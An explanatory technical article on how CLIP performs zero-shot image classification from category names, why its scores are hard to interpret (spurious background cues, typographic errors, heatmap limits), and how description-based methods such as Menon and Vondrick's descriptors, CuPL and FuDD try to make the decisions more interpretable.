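# Category names or descriptions: what cues drive CLIP's zero-shot image classification

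## How CLIP classifies an image by category name

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a computer-vision model that OpenAI released in 2021, measures how well a piece of text fits an image. An ordinary image classifier learns a fixed list of categories from labelled examples of each. With CLIP, a user writes down some category names, and the model compares the image with each name and returns the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled training images for the task. The method gives each category one score without explaining it, so some researchers have tried using CLIP to score images against described features instead, such as "tiger, which has stripes".

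### Two encoders and a shared space

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns pixels into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which turns a string of words into another list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with several hundred dimensions, scaled to length one. The similarity of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Because the arrows have length one, the cosine equals the dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results).

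The text encoder is a Transformer, the design behind most language models. Depending on the version of CLIP, the image encoder is either a ResNet, an older convolutional design, or a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. Names like ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 give the encoder's type, its size (base or large) and the width of a patch in pixels. The base models produce embeddings of 512 numbers, and the large ones produce embeddings of 768.

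Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both halves together on 400 million images with their captions. They gathered these from the public internet with a list of 500,000 search queries, keeping at most 20,000 pairs per query. Training goes batch by batch. Take N pairs, embed everything, and compute the similarity of every image with every caption. That gives an N × N grid with N true pairs on the diagonal and N² − N mismatches elsewhere. Each training step adjusts the encoders so as to raise the diagonal and lower the rest. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, spell out the image-to-text half of the objective. For the i-th image in the batch, the loss is

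$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where *s_ij* is the similarity of the i-th image and the j-th caption (so *s_ii* belongs to a true pair), and τ (the temperature) is a positive number that training also adjusts. Training lowers the average of this loss over all N images. The other half swaps the roles and asks for the right image given the caption.

CLIP's training doesn't use a list of categories, but each step is in effect a classification problem, in which the model has to match each image to its caption from among all the captions in the batch. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. Zero-shot classification poses the same problem, except that the user writes the list of captions. It works to the extent that people on the internet write the name of a thing near pictures of it. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification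 via Description from Large Language Models*, give the example of the word "hen", which tends to appear near images of hens.

### From names to a decision

The name-based procedure has five steps.

1. Put each category name into a template, usually "a photo of a {name}". OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's announcement of the model, uses the pair "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat".
2. Embed each of the resulting texts with the text encoder. They do not depend on the image, so this needs doing only once per list of categories.
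3. Embed the image with the image encoder.
4. Compute the similarity of the image embedding with each text embedding.
5. Choose the category with the largest similarity.

Han, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Visual Explainers*, write this in one line:

$$\tilde{c} = \underset{c \in \mathcal{C}}{\arg\max}\ \cos\big(\phi_I(x),\ \phi_T(f(c))\big)$$

Here *x* is the image, 𝒞 is the set of candidate categories and *c* is any category in it. The function *f* puts the category name into the template, φ_I is the image encoder, φ_T is the text encoder and cos is the similarity. "Arg max" means "the *c* for which the following quantity is largest", and that *c* is the predicted category, c̃. This is a linear classifier, and the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) treats the embedded names as its fixed classification weights. CLIP's text encoder computes these weights from words, whereas a conventional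 classifier learns them from labelled images.

This example shows the arithmetic with invented numbers and three dimensions instead of 512. Suppose the image encoder maps a photograph to (0.80, 0.60, 0.00), and the candidates are hen, owl and tiger.

| Category | Text embedding (invented) | Dot product with the image | Similarity | × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hen | (0.20, 0.20, 0.96) | 0.16 + 0.12 + 0 | 0.28 | 28 |
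| owl | (0.12, 0.24, 0.96) | 0.096 + 0.144 + 0 | 0.24 | 24 |
| tiger | (0.10, 0.20, 0.97) | 0.08 + 0.12 + 0 | 0.20 | 20 |

CLIP's answer is "hen". The margin is the winner's score minus a rival's. With scores multiplied by 100, as is usual when reporting CLIP scores, the margin is 4 points over "owl" and 8 over "tiger".

### Why the scores look low and close together

A similarity of 0.28 is normal for a correct answer in CLIP, even though a perfect match would score 1. Xue, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees*, measured scores on six image datasets, using texts that joined the right category name to a fitting feature. Average scores ran from 18.6 on satellite images to 26.5 on photographs of pets. With names alone, the right label scored an average of 5.91 points higher than a wrong one, but the margin was 10.18 points on the pets and only 0.99 on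 the satellite images. These averages include obviously wrong labels, so the margin over the closest wrong label, which decides the classification, will usually be smaller.

The training objective is part of the explanation. Adding the same constant to every similarity in the grid does not change the loss, because the constant cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. Training therefore pushes a true pair's similarity above those of the mismatched pairs, but does not require it to be near 1.

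Liang and colleagues took 5,000 embeddings from each of three trained encoders and compared those from the same encoder with each other. The average similarities were 0.56, 0.47 and 0.51, and even the least similar pair in each set had a positive similarity, so each encoder uses only a narrow cone of the available space. Embeddings from untrained networks are even more similar, averaging 0.99 for a ResNet with random weights. Different random starting weights produce different cones, so CLIP's image and text cones begin apart, and the contrastive objective keeps them apart. The embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1, and in trained CLIP the centre of the image embeddings is 0.82 from the centre of the text embeddings. Liang and colleagues call this separation the modality gap. The invented example includes such a gap because all three texts share a large third coordinate that the image lacks.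 The gap is not clearly a defect, since widening it sometimes improved zero-shot accuracy in their tests.

The exact position of the band of scores is less certain. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports an average image-text similarity of around zero on a set of captioned photographs, well below what one would expect from Xue and colleagues' scores, even for wrong labels. The two measurements used different images and texts, and perhaps different trained models, and any of these differences could shift the band. A score of 25 therefore means little on its own, and a threshold tuned on one CLIP model may be useless on another.

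Comparing texts with each other can also mislead. *Cross the Gap* (2025) points out that CLIP's training objective constrains the distance between images and texts but not the distance between texts. Two phrases can therefore fit an image equally well and still lie far apart.

### Softmax and temperature

Similarities are not probabilities. They can be negative and they do not sum to one. To get percentages, one passes them through the softmax function, which *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) gives in its usual form. Writing *s_c* for the similarity of category *c*,

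$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s_c/\tau)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(s_{c'}/\tau)}$$

This is the same fraction as in the training objective, with category names in place of captions. The temperature τ sets how sharply the formula separates close scores. With τ = 1, the example above gives hen 34.7%, owl 33.3% and tiger 32.0%. With τ = 0.07, the value Radford and colleagues used at the start of training, the split is about 53%, 30% and 17%. With τ = 0.01, it is 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. Temperature changes these probabilities but not the similarities or the category CLIP chooses.

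Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100, and Liang and colleagues give CLIP's final temperature as 1/100, which is at the cap. The × 100 scale comes from this multiplier, and on that scale each point of margin multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.7. The average gap of 5.91 points that Xue and colleagues measured corresponds to odds of roughly 370 to 1, and the 0.99-point gap on satellite images to less than 3 to 1.

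Softmax divides 100% among the names on the list, whatever the image contains, so 98.2% for hen does not mean a 98.2% chance that the photograph shows a hen. If all three similarities were 0.10 lower, as might happen with a photograph of something else, the percentages would stay the same. Removing owl from the list would raise hen to 99.97%, even though the image and the hen text had not changed.

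### Templates and prompt ensembles

The prompt is "a photo of a hen" rather than "hen" because captions on the internet are seldom a single word, so a bare name is an unusual input for the text encoder. Radford and colleagues found that the template alone raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 everyday categories.

The wording of a prompt can also clarify which sense of a word is meant. ImageNet includes both construction cranes and the birds called cranes, and a "boxer" in a collection of pet photographs is a dog, though the text encoder might as easily embed the word as an athlete. Radford and colleagues therefore adapted the template to the dataset, using "a photo of a {name}, a type of pet" for pets and "a satellite photo of a {name}" for satellite images. These prompts already go slightly beyond the category name, since the added words give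 CLIP information about the domain.

A prompt ensemble combines several wordings of the same name. For ImageNet, the CLIP team wrote 80 templates by hand, including "a bad photo of a {name}", "a sculpture of a {name}", "graffiti of a {name}", "a tattoo of a {name}" and "the embroidered {name}". Most of these are false of most images, but the average over all 80 represents the category more reliably than any single wording. The ensemble raised accuracy by another 3.5 points over the single template, bringing the total gain from wording to almost 5 points.

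The averaging takes place among the text embeddings, before any image comes in. With **t**₁ to **t**_M for the M wordings of one name and **v** for the image,

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{t}_m\Big) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}_m$$

so scoring against the average embedding is the same as averaging the M scores. One can store a single vector per category, and 80 templates cost no more per image than one. There is a small wrinkle. An average of unit arrows is shorter than one unless they all coincide, and the usual practice is to stretch it back to length one. This slightly raises the (positive) score of a category whose wordings scatter widely, relative to one whose wordings agree.

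The number of wordings matters when comparing published results. Radford and colleagues report 76.2% on ImageNet for their best model, ViT-L/14 at a resolution of 336 pixels. Menon and Vondrick's name-based baseline for the same model is 72.97%. The gap of 3.2 points is close to the gain from the 80 templates, which probably explain most of it. Because CLIP's zero-shot accuracy depends on the wordings used, anyone who claims to beat it needs to specify which version they compared against.

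### Datasets and later encoders

Eight datasets recur in research on this subject. The accuracies below are Menon and Vondrick's name-based baselines for the smallest and largest of the four CLIP models they ran. They did not report accuracies for the last two datasets.

| Dataset | Contents | Categories | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14, 336 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | everyday objects and animals | 1,000 | 58.46% | 72.97% |
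| CUB | bird species | 200 | 51.95% | 63.41% |
| EuroSAT | land use in satellite images | 10 | 43.84% | 44.80% |
| Food101 | dishes | 101 | 79.31% | 92.23% |
| Oxford Pets | cat and dog breeds | 37 | 79.94% | 88.20% |
| Describable Textures | textures such as "striped" or "bubbly" | 47 | 41.38% | 52.39% |
| Flowers102 | flower species | 102 | – | – |
| Stanford Cars | car makes and models | 196 | – | – |

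EuroSAT has the fewest categories, so random guessing would score about 10%, yet CLIP does worse on it than on 200 species of bird. The larger model barely improves accuracy. Few people caption satellite tiles with their land use, which may be why the category names carry so little information about the images.

All these figures come from the 2021 models, so the accuracies in the table don't show what current encoders can do. Later encoders of the same general kind include Google's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder and Meta CLIP 2, all from 2025. The name-based procedure has changed much less. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) still puts each category name into a template, encodes the text and the image with separate encoders, and picks the category with the largest cosine similarity. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) continues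 work on the underlying design.

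## What a category-name score leaves unexplained

In 2022, Menon and Vondrick objected that the name-based procedure does not let users see why CLIP chose a category or adjust the criteria behind the choice. The missing explanation is the more basic problem, because users can hardly correct the criteria without knowing what CLIP responded to.

### One score, many possible criteria

A category-name score does not determine which visual cue the model used. Suppose two models each give a photograph of a tiger in a jungle a similarity of 0.28 with "a photo of a tiger". Model A responds to the stripes, while model B responds to the jungle because most of the tigers in its training images stood in one. If the models also agree on the scores for all the other names, their margins and softmax percentages match as well, and only other images can reveal the difference. For a tiger on a concrete floor,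 model A might still give 0.28 while model B drops to 0.20, and for an empty jungle the scores would be reversed.

High accuracy does not settle the matter either. If every tiger in the test set stands in a jungle, both models can label all of them correctly. Separating the two takes photographs in which stripes and jungle come apart, and one has to suspect the jungle before going to look for them. (A real model probably uses some of both. The question is then how much each contributes, and the score is no more help with that.)

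CLIP probably relies partly on the jungle, because its training rewards whatever helps match an image with its caption, and a jungle helps if images whose captions mention tigers usually show one. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) analyze a simplified model with linear encoders and two features, one belonging to the object and one to the background. They prove that the trained model makes large errors on images where the background and label disagree if the two almost always agreed in training and the background's signal was at least as strong as the object's.

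### Why the embedding does not help

A similarity is a sum of 512 or 768 products, one per coordinate, so we can split it exactly into each coordinate's contribution. In the invented hen example, the similarity of 0.28 was 0.16 + 0.12 + 0. But nobody assigned features such as "beak" or "feathers" to particular coordinates, and the training objective doesn't encourage individual coordinates to match anything we have a name for.

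The breakdown is also arbitrary. Take any rotation *R* and apply it to every image embedding **v** and every text embedding **t**. Then

$$(R\mathbf{v})\cdot(R\mathbf{t}) = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}$$

so every similarity, every decision and the training loss stay the same, while the individual products change. In the hen example, a turn of about 37 degrees in the plane of the first two coordinates takes the image to (1, 0, 0) and the hen text to (0.28, 0.04, 0.96). The products are now 0.28, 0 and 0. The first coordinate appears to have done all the work, although the classifier behaves exactly as before.

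Researchers can search for more meaningful directions than the coordinate axes. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an encoder's output as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They labelled each direction with the text that best fitted the images on which it was most active. This gave 5,363 distinct labels, compared with fewer than 500 for principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data. But for most of the autoencoder's directions, the images that activated them most had little visible in common. Such methods can explain part of a name-based decision, but they require substantial training and labelling beyond the classification procedure itself.

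### Errors with a hidden cause

Menon and Vondrick show a photograph of an airliner that CLIP labelled an albatross. Pictures of airliners and albatrosses often share outstretched wings and open sky, and either could have caused the error. If the sky was responsible, CLIP should correctly label an airliner parked at a gate, but if it was the wings, CLIP could make the same mistake there. Next to the photograph, Menon and Vondrick print the low scores that their description-based classifier, which got the image right, gave to the features of an albatross. These scores explain why that classifier rejected "albatross", but not why the name-based one chose it.

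Sometimes a category name scores high because the word is written in the picture. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that CLIP had learned to read and was using text to classify images. In the best-known demonstration, someone sticks a paper label with the word "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP's zero-shot answer becomes "iPod". The high score could mean that CLIP confuses the fruit with a music player. It could also mean that a caption for such a photograph might well contain the word "iPod", and that the list of categories has no entry for an apple with a label on it.

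Dreyer and colleagues looked for hidden criteria systematically. For each ImageNet category, they recorded how much each of their directions usually contributes to the score. They took images from outside the category that scored high and flagged any direction whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above its usual level. They inspected these by hand and found over 220 failure cases. Some involved text in the image, and others came from ambiguous names like "crane", compound names like "Egyptian cat", or accidental visual associations. Larger CLIP models did better but still had the problem.

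CLIP can accidentally associate a category with another object in the scene. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that the accuracy of a ResNet version of CLIP on baby pacifiers drops by 69.1% when there is no baby in the image. Testing it only on pictures of babies with pacifiers would therefore overstate how well it recognises pacifiers.

### How much CLIP relies on backgrounds

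The Waterbirds dataset tests whether a model relies on the background by pasting birds cut out of one set of photographs onto backgrounds from another. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP classified 88.3% of waterbirds correctly on water and 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. The background matters here, though the task has only two categories and the images are montages.

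Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal to test CLIP with real photographs. They collected pictures of animals from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, removed the poor-quality ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran a CLIP model on the pictures, with all 1,000 ImageNet names as candidates, and kept the animals for which accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the "hard" group. The dataset covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. Accuracy for polar bears, for example, was 97.62% on snow and 70.91% on grass.

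| Model | Trained on | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (sorted the photos) | LAION-400M captions | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's captions | 69.13% | 45.62% | 23.5 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 px | OpenAI's captions | 86.36% | 73.14% | 13.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet labels | 79.84% | 64.36% | 15.5 |

The model that sorted the photographs has the largest drop, as one would expect when its own mistakes define "hard". OpenAI's models took no part in the sorting and still lose 13 to 24 points. But the last row should give one pause. A conventional classifier of the same design as the small CLIP models, trained on labelled images without any captions, also loses 15.5 points. Wang and colleagues take its smaller drop as a sign that CLIP has picked up associations peculiar to captioned web data. It could equally be that the hard photographs are partly just hard,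 with smaller animals or odder poses. (The conventional classifier may use backgrounds too, so one cannot simply subtract its drop from CLIP's.)

Researchers have also tested whether suppressing the background helps. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used masks to isolate the object, and accuracy improved on CounterAnimal and on other datasets with misleading backgrounds. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to measure how many CounterAnimal errors come from the background. Their method groups image patches with similar embeddings, blocks the image encoder from using one group at a time, and records how far the image's similarity to the category name falls. They count an error as background-driven if the regions that matter most to the winning name overlap mainly with the background.

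On CounterAnimal, the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues classed 6.23% and 7.26% of these errors, respectively, as background-driven. Those errors make up about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, so they account for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most of the errors, CLIP mistook one animal for a similar one, such as a jaguar for a cheetah. Correct answers can also rest on the background. CLIP recognised a water ouzel, a bird of fast streams, from the water around it, and that answer still counts towards its accuracy.

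The estimate of 1.4 points is probably too low because the method examines only the winning name's score, while the decision depends on its margin over the runner-up. If CLIP labels a jaguar "cheetah", the cat may account for most of the image's similarity to both names, but the dry grass behind it could still account for the small difference between the two scores.

Agarwal and colleagues then built a more controlled test called COVAR. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet categories and had an image-editing model place each object in 20 different settings. ViT-B/16's accuracy was an average of 23.78 points lower on the edited images than on the original photographs. Accuracy hardly changed for some categories but fell by more than 50 points for others. Background-driven errors rose to 15.6% of the total, and to 33.9% when the object was also made smaller. An image editor can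 distort the object or leave artefacts, so the change of setting may not account for the whole drop.

The problem persists in newer encoders. On the same edited images, the best SigLIP 2 model scored 64.9% and the best OpenAI model scored 57.6%. But the background drove 20.3% of the SigLIP 2 model's errors, compared with 15.3% of the OpenAI model's. *SwordBench* (2026) still cites the CounterAnimal drop as evidence that CLIP bases its predictions partly on context. That conclusion seems safe, but the size of the effect is uncertain and varies so much between categories that an average is a poor guide to any one of them.

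### What a heatmap adds and omits

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a score. It helps distinguish the two tiger models, since model A's map would highlight the animal and model B's would highlight the trees. It would also help with the apple, if the colour fell on the paper label.

A heatmap cannot separate properties that occupy the same pixels. A tiger's stripes, orange colour and fur texture are all in the same place, so a map that covers the animal is compatible with any of them. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2024) gives the example of dog breeds, where the map may highlight the whole dog. This confirms that the model used the right object but doesn't show whether the nose, ears or snout mattered. A sharper map can narrow this down when the feature is a separate part. In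 one of Agarwal and colleagues' examples, their map of a shark concentrates on the teeth. Even then, the user has to supply the word "teeth" and guess whether their shape, colour or number made the difference.

Menon and Vondrick also question whether heatmaps are faithful, since a heatmap is made after the decision and may not reflect what produced it. A deletion test checks this by replacing the highest-ranked pixels with noise, a few at a time, and tracking how fast accuracy falls. A smaller area under the accuracy curve means that the map highlighted pixels the model needed. On ImageNet, Agarwal and colleagues report areas of 0.34 for Grad-CAM, a widely used older method, 0.25 for Grad-ECLIP, a method designed for CLIP, and 0.18 for their own. The model was the same each time, so a user who picks the wrong method can get a considerably less faithful map. Even a good result on this test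 shows only that the map marks the right location.

### Rewording as a way to change the criteria

Users can adjust the criteria by changing the text, as the CLIP team did with its templates for pets and satellite images, so the complaint that they have no mechanism for this is too strong if taken literally. Such edits work well when the user already knows what is wrong and can describe it.

Changing which cues CLIP relies on by editing the prompt is much harder when the user can't see those cues. Suppose a user suspects that CLIP is relying on the jungle background and tries "a photo of a tiger in a zoo". The new prompt might give the trees less weight, but it might also give weight to fences, concrete and visitors, which are just another background. If the score of a jungle photograph falls from 0.28 to 0.26, the user can't tell whether the jungle or the tiger's stripes now count for less.

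The remaining option is to try many wordings on labelled photographs and keep the most accurate. This requires the labelled images that zero-shot classification was meant to do without. It also selects only for accuracy on those photographs, which a classifier can achieve with the wrong criterion. Menon and Vondrick note that the CLIP team developed its 80 ImageNet templates over the course of a year.

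Rewording a prompt also has uneven effects. Dreyer and colleagues tested whether templates and more detailed descriptions helped CLIP distinguish real members of a category from images it had mistaken for them. Richer prompts helped overall, most of all when text in the image had caused the mistake. Templates such as "an image of..." helped much less with names that have several meanings. A user choosing a template would have had trouble predicting this, though one can think of reasons afterwards.

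Even when training captions mention the background, CLIP may still learn to associate it with the object. Wang and colleagues made a dataset of nine kinds of object, with 80% of the training images of each kind sharing a background colour. They continued training CLIP on it, once with captions naming only the object and once with captions naming both the object and the colour. Neither version was noticeably more robust to a change of background colour than a model trained as an ordinary classifier.

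Menon and Vondrick instead score each category on a list of written features. A user who objects to a feature can then rewrite it, as Menon and Vondrick did with the groom's tuxedo in the "wedding" category.

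## Building a classifier from descriptions

A description-based classifier needs a list of features for each category, a way to turn each feature into text that CLIP can embed, and a rule for combining the scores. Writing the lists by hand for ImageNet's 1,000 categories would take a long time, so Menon and Vondrick generated them with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The procedure requires no training and leaves CLIP unchanged.

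### Asking for the features

The prompt consists of the question "What are useful features for distinguishing a {name} in a photo?" and the beginning of an answer. This beginning is a statement that there are several useful visual features, followed by a hyphen on a new line. GPT-3 continues the text it is given, so the hyphen is usually enough to make it write a bulleted list. A program then splits the list into lines and removes the hyphens, and each line is a descriptor.

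Menon and Vondrick used the GPT-3 model text-davinci-002, with a limit of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer and a temperature of 0.7. This is a softmax temperature like CLIP's, but it applies to the choice of the next token, and higher values give more varied text. At 0.7, the same prompt can produce different lists on different runs, so an exact replication needs the original lists as well as the prompt.

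The list format is more reliable when one or two worked examples come before the question. Their example lists seven features of a lemur, including "long tail", "large eyes" and "wet and hairless nose with curved nostrils". GPT-3 also wrote this example. They did not tune the prompt after generating the ImageNet descriptors, so a better prompt probably exists.

### From a phrase to a category score

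1. Join each descriptor to its category name in the form "{name} which (is/has/etc) {descriptor}", as in "tiger, which has stripes".
2. Embed each of these texts once with CLIP's text encoder.
3. Embed the image and compute its similarity with every text.
4. Average the similarities within each category.
5. Choose the category with the highest average.

The first step needs a small rule for the verb, because GPT-3's phrases vary in form. The lists on Menon and Vondrick's project page include "a dish of seafood", which needs "which is", and "chocolate chips", which needs "which has". A phrase beginning with "may be" needs only "which". *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) starts the text with "A photo of a {name}" instead, so that the descriptors are the only difference from the usual name-based prompt.

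In symbols, the score of category *c* for image *x* is

$$s(c,x) = \frac{1}{|D(c)|}\sum_{d \in D(c)} \phi(d,x)$$

where *D(c)* is the category's set of descriptors, |*D(c)*| is how many there are, and φ(*d*, *x*) measures how well descriptor *d* fits the image. For one image on the project page, the five descriptors of ceviche (raw fish in citrus juice) have similarities of 28.7, 28.5, 28.2, 28.0 and 27.6 on the × 100 scale. Their average, about 28.2, is the score for "ceviche".

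Menon and Vondrick define φ as the log probability that the descriptor applies to the image, but compute it as CLIP's similarity. Anyone building the classifier should use the similarity, since the two can rank categories differently. Suppose a photograph clearly shows three of a category's four features and cuts off the fourth, giving probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. The average log probability is −1.23. Another category with four doubtful features, each at 0.4, scores higher, with an average of −0.92. With similarities, the first category might have 28, 28, 28 and 22, and the second 25 throughout, so the first would score higher, with an average of 26.5. If the probabilities came from a single softmax over all the descriptor texts, their logs would differ from the similarities only by a common scale and shift, and the winner would not change.

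### Why the category name stays in the text

The meaning of many descriptors depends on the category. Menon and Vondrick point out that a mouse's "long tail" is shorter than an elephant's "short tail". The phrase "long tail" alone has the same embedding for every animal, whereas "mouse, which has a long tail" lets the text encoder take the animal into account. Including the name also distinguishes categories that share a descriptor. GPT-3 listed "cash register" for both the shoe store and the barber shop, and without the names, that descriptor would add the same similarity to both totals.

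Including the category name in each descriptor has a drawback, because the score then depends on the name as well as the feature. A photo of a mouse from the front, with no tail in view, may still match "mouse, which has a long tail" better than most other texts on the list. Menon and Vondrick expect the score to be lower when the feature is missing, but it does not fall as low as it would if the text described only the feature.

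### Mean or maximum

With averaging, a category can still score highest when some of its features are out of view. Dividing by the number of descriptors keeps categories with long lists from having an advantage. CLIP's similarities are nearly always positive here, so a plain sum would give a category with seven descriptors at 24 each a total of 168, and one with five descriptors at 28 each a total of 140.

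A category can also be scored by its best-fitting descriptor instead of by the mean over all its descriptors. Roth and colleagues compared the two rules on 11 datasets with the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. Average accuracy was 56.05% with the mean and 54.74% with the maximum, which was slightly below the 55.01% that CLIP reached with names alone. The mean did better on ten of the datasets, but its lead varied a lot. EuroSAT and Places365, a dataset of scenes, account for about two-thirds of the total difference. On Oxford Pets, the one exception, the maximum was 1.5 points more accurate.

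The food example shows how the maximum can go wrong. Cannoli averages 25.54 on the same image, 2.6 points behind ceviche. But one of its descriptors, "chocolate chips", has a similarity of 27.6, well above the other four, so under the maximum rule ceviche's lead shrinks to 1.1 points. The more categories there are, the more likely it is that a descriptor from a wrong category will score higher than every descriptor of the correct one. A category with a longer list also has more chances of a high score.

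Roth and colleagues read the result as a sign that CLIP makes little use of what the descriptors mean, since if it did, choosing the best-matching descriptor should help. This conclusion seems premature. The maximum uses only one descriptor's score and is sensitive to outliers, so it could do worse than the mean even if CLIP captured the meaning of every descriptor. The comparison is a good reason to use the mean, but other experiments are needed to tell whether the accuracy gain comes from the descriptors.

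### Which sources give useful descriptors

GPT-3 can describe what things look like without having seen an image, because the text it learned from often describes their appearance. Smaller language models are worse at this. Menon and Vondrick generated descriptors with OPT, a series of language models of different sizes, and found that those from the small models made CLIP less accurate than it was with names alone. Descriptors improved accuracy only when the language model was above a certain size, for both small and large versions of CLIP. Menon and Vondrick suggest that the smaller models have learned too little about the visual world.

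Reference works are not a good substitute for GPT-3's descriptors. With Wiktionary definitions, ImageNet accuracy for the largest CLIP model fell to 69.21%, from about 73% with names alone. Menon and Vondrick suspect this is because definitions seldom describe appearance. They report that WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, helped the two smaller CLIP models a little and hurt the two larger ones. The WordNet result may be unreliable, because the same four figures appear elsewhere in their appendix as the results of a different experiment, and one of the two sets is probably a copying error.

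### CuPL: whole sentences and one vector

In *What does a platypus look like?*, Pratt, Covert and colleagues also use GPT-3 to describe categories, but they ask it for sentences instead of a list, a method they call CuPL (Customized Prompts via Language models). For ImageNet, they wrote five questions or instructions, such as "What does a {name} look like?" and "How can you identify a {name}?", and generated ten answers to each. They set the temperature to 0.99 to vary the answers, and ended each one at its first full stop. This gives 50 sentences per category, such as "A tree frog looks like a small frog with large eyes." A simpler version uses the same three general questions for every dataset. The questions can include the type of category, as in "Describe a pet boxer", because names like "boxer" are ambiguous.

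The sentences replace the hand-written templates in a prompt ensemble. CuPL averages the sentences' 50 embeddings, scales the result to length one, and compares the image with that single vector.

Menon and Vondrick consider this order of operations an important difference, because averaging separate similarities lets the user break the score down by descriptor. CuPL normally reports its score without such a breakdown. But averaging embeddings is equivalent to averaging scores, apart from the stretching, so a user who kept the 50 sentence embeddings could recover each sentence's share of a CuPL score.

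The sentences themselves are a bigger obstacle to interpreting the score. One CuPL sentence describes a lorikeet as a small to medium-sized parrot with brightly coloured plumage. If an image matches this sentence well, the user can't tell whether size, kind or colour was responsible. Other sentences for the same bird may repeat the colour and add other details, so it is hard to total the contribution of any one feature. Pratt and colleagues accept that a structured list makes it easier to see which attributes contributed to a prediction, but they suspect that its strict format reduces accuracy somewhat.

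The stretching favours categories with more varied wordings, which can change the decision. In an invented example, two categories have 50 sentences each, and an image has an average similarity of 0.25 with both sets. If the sentences for the first category have an average similarity of 0.9 with each other, and those for the second have 0.8, the final scores are about 0.263 and 0.279. The second category wins by 1.6 points on the × 100 scale. Menon and Vondrick's score does not favour varied wordings in this way.

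### FuDD: descriptions for telling two categories apart

GPT-3 receives one category name at a time, so its list of distinguishing features can't take the other categories into account. Esfandiarpoor and Bach (2024), in *Follow-up Differential Descriptions*, give the example of a sparrow, whose brown colour separates it from a goldfinch but not from a wren. The sparrow's conical bill is the useful feature for telling it from a wren.

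Their method, FuDD, classifies each image twice.

1. Score the image with ordinary prompts and keep the *k* most similar categories, for example ten.
2. For each pair of these categories, ask a language model for captions that describe the visible differences. The answer names a characteristic, such as bill colour, and gives one caption for each category. The black-footed albatross gets a yellow bill and the Laysan albatross a pink one.
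3. For each category, pool all the captions that contrast it with the other candidates, and average their embeddings.
4. Classify the image again, choosing only among the *k* candidates.

Esfandiarpoor and Bach used GPT-3.5, a later OpenAI model, and included two worked examples in the prompt, one pairing a field sparrow with an Acadian flycatcher and the other a cornet with a flute. Ten candidates make 45 pairs, but one can generate the captions in advance and reuse them. Covering all 19,900 pairs of bird species in CUB cost $15.47. For ImageNet, they limited the captions to pairs of categories that the small CLIP model separated poorly, which reduced the cost from $388 to about $60.

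FuDD's captions can help explain why one category beat another. They describe a Tennessee warbler as having "two white wing bars" when the alternative is a mangrove cuckoo, which has none, and a yellow breast when the alternative is a black-throated sparrow. A user could compare the image with both wing-bar captions to see which fits better. By default, FuDD averages the captions like a prompt ensemble, but the labels and pairings needed for this comparison are available.

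Such a comparison would explain only part of the margin, because the warbler's final score also includes captions that contrast it with the other eight candidates. The first round, which eliminates all categories except the candidates, still relies on ordinary prompts. Some captions also make sense only as half of a pair. One describes the warbler as "smaller in size" in comparison with a Caspian tern, but CLIP embeds that caption without the tern's.

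Esfandiarpoor and Bach also tested whether captions work better when they describe features that distinguish the candidate categories. They compared FuDD's captions, which describe such features, with captions about other characteristics of the same categories. They added rewordings to both sets so that a difference in the number of captions would not explain the result. FuDD's captions did better in all 18 comparisons (nine datasets with two CLIP models), by 0.03 to 2.55 points and about 0.9 on average. This suggests that the choice of features makes a real but modest difference.

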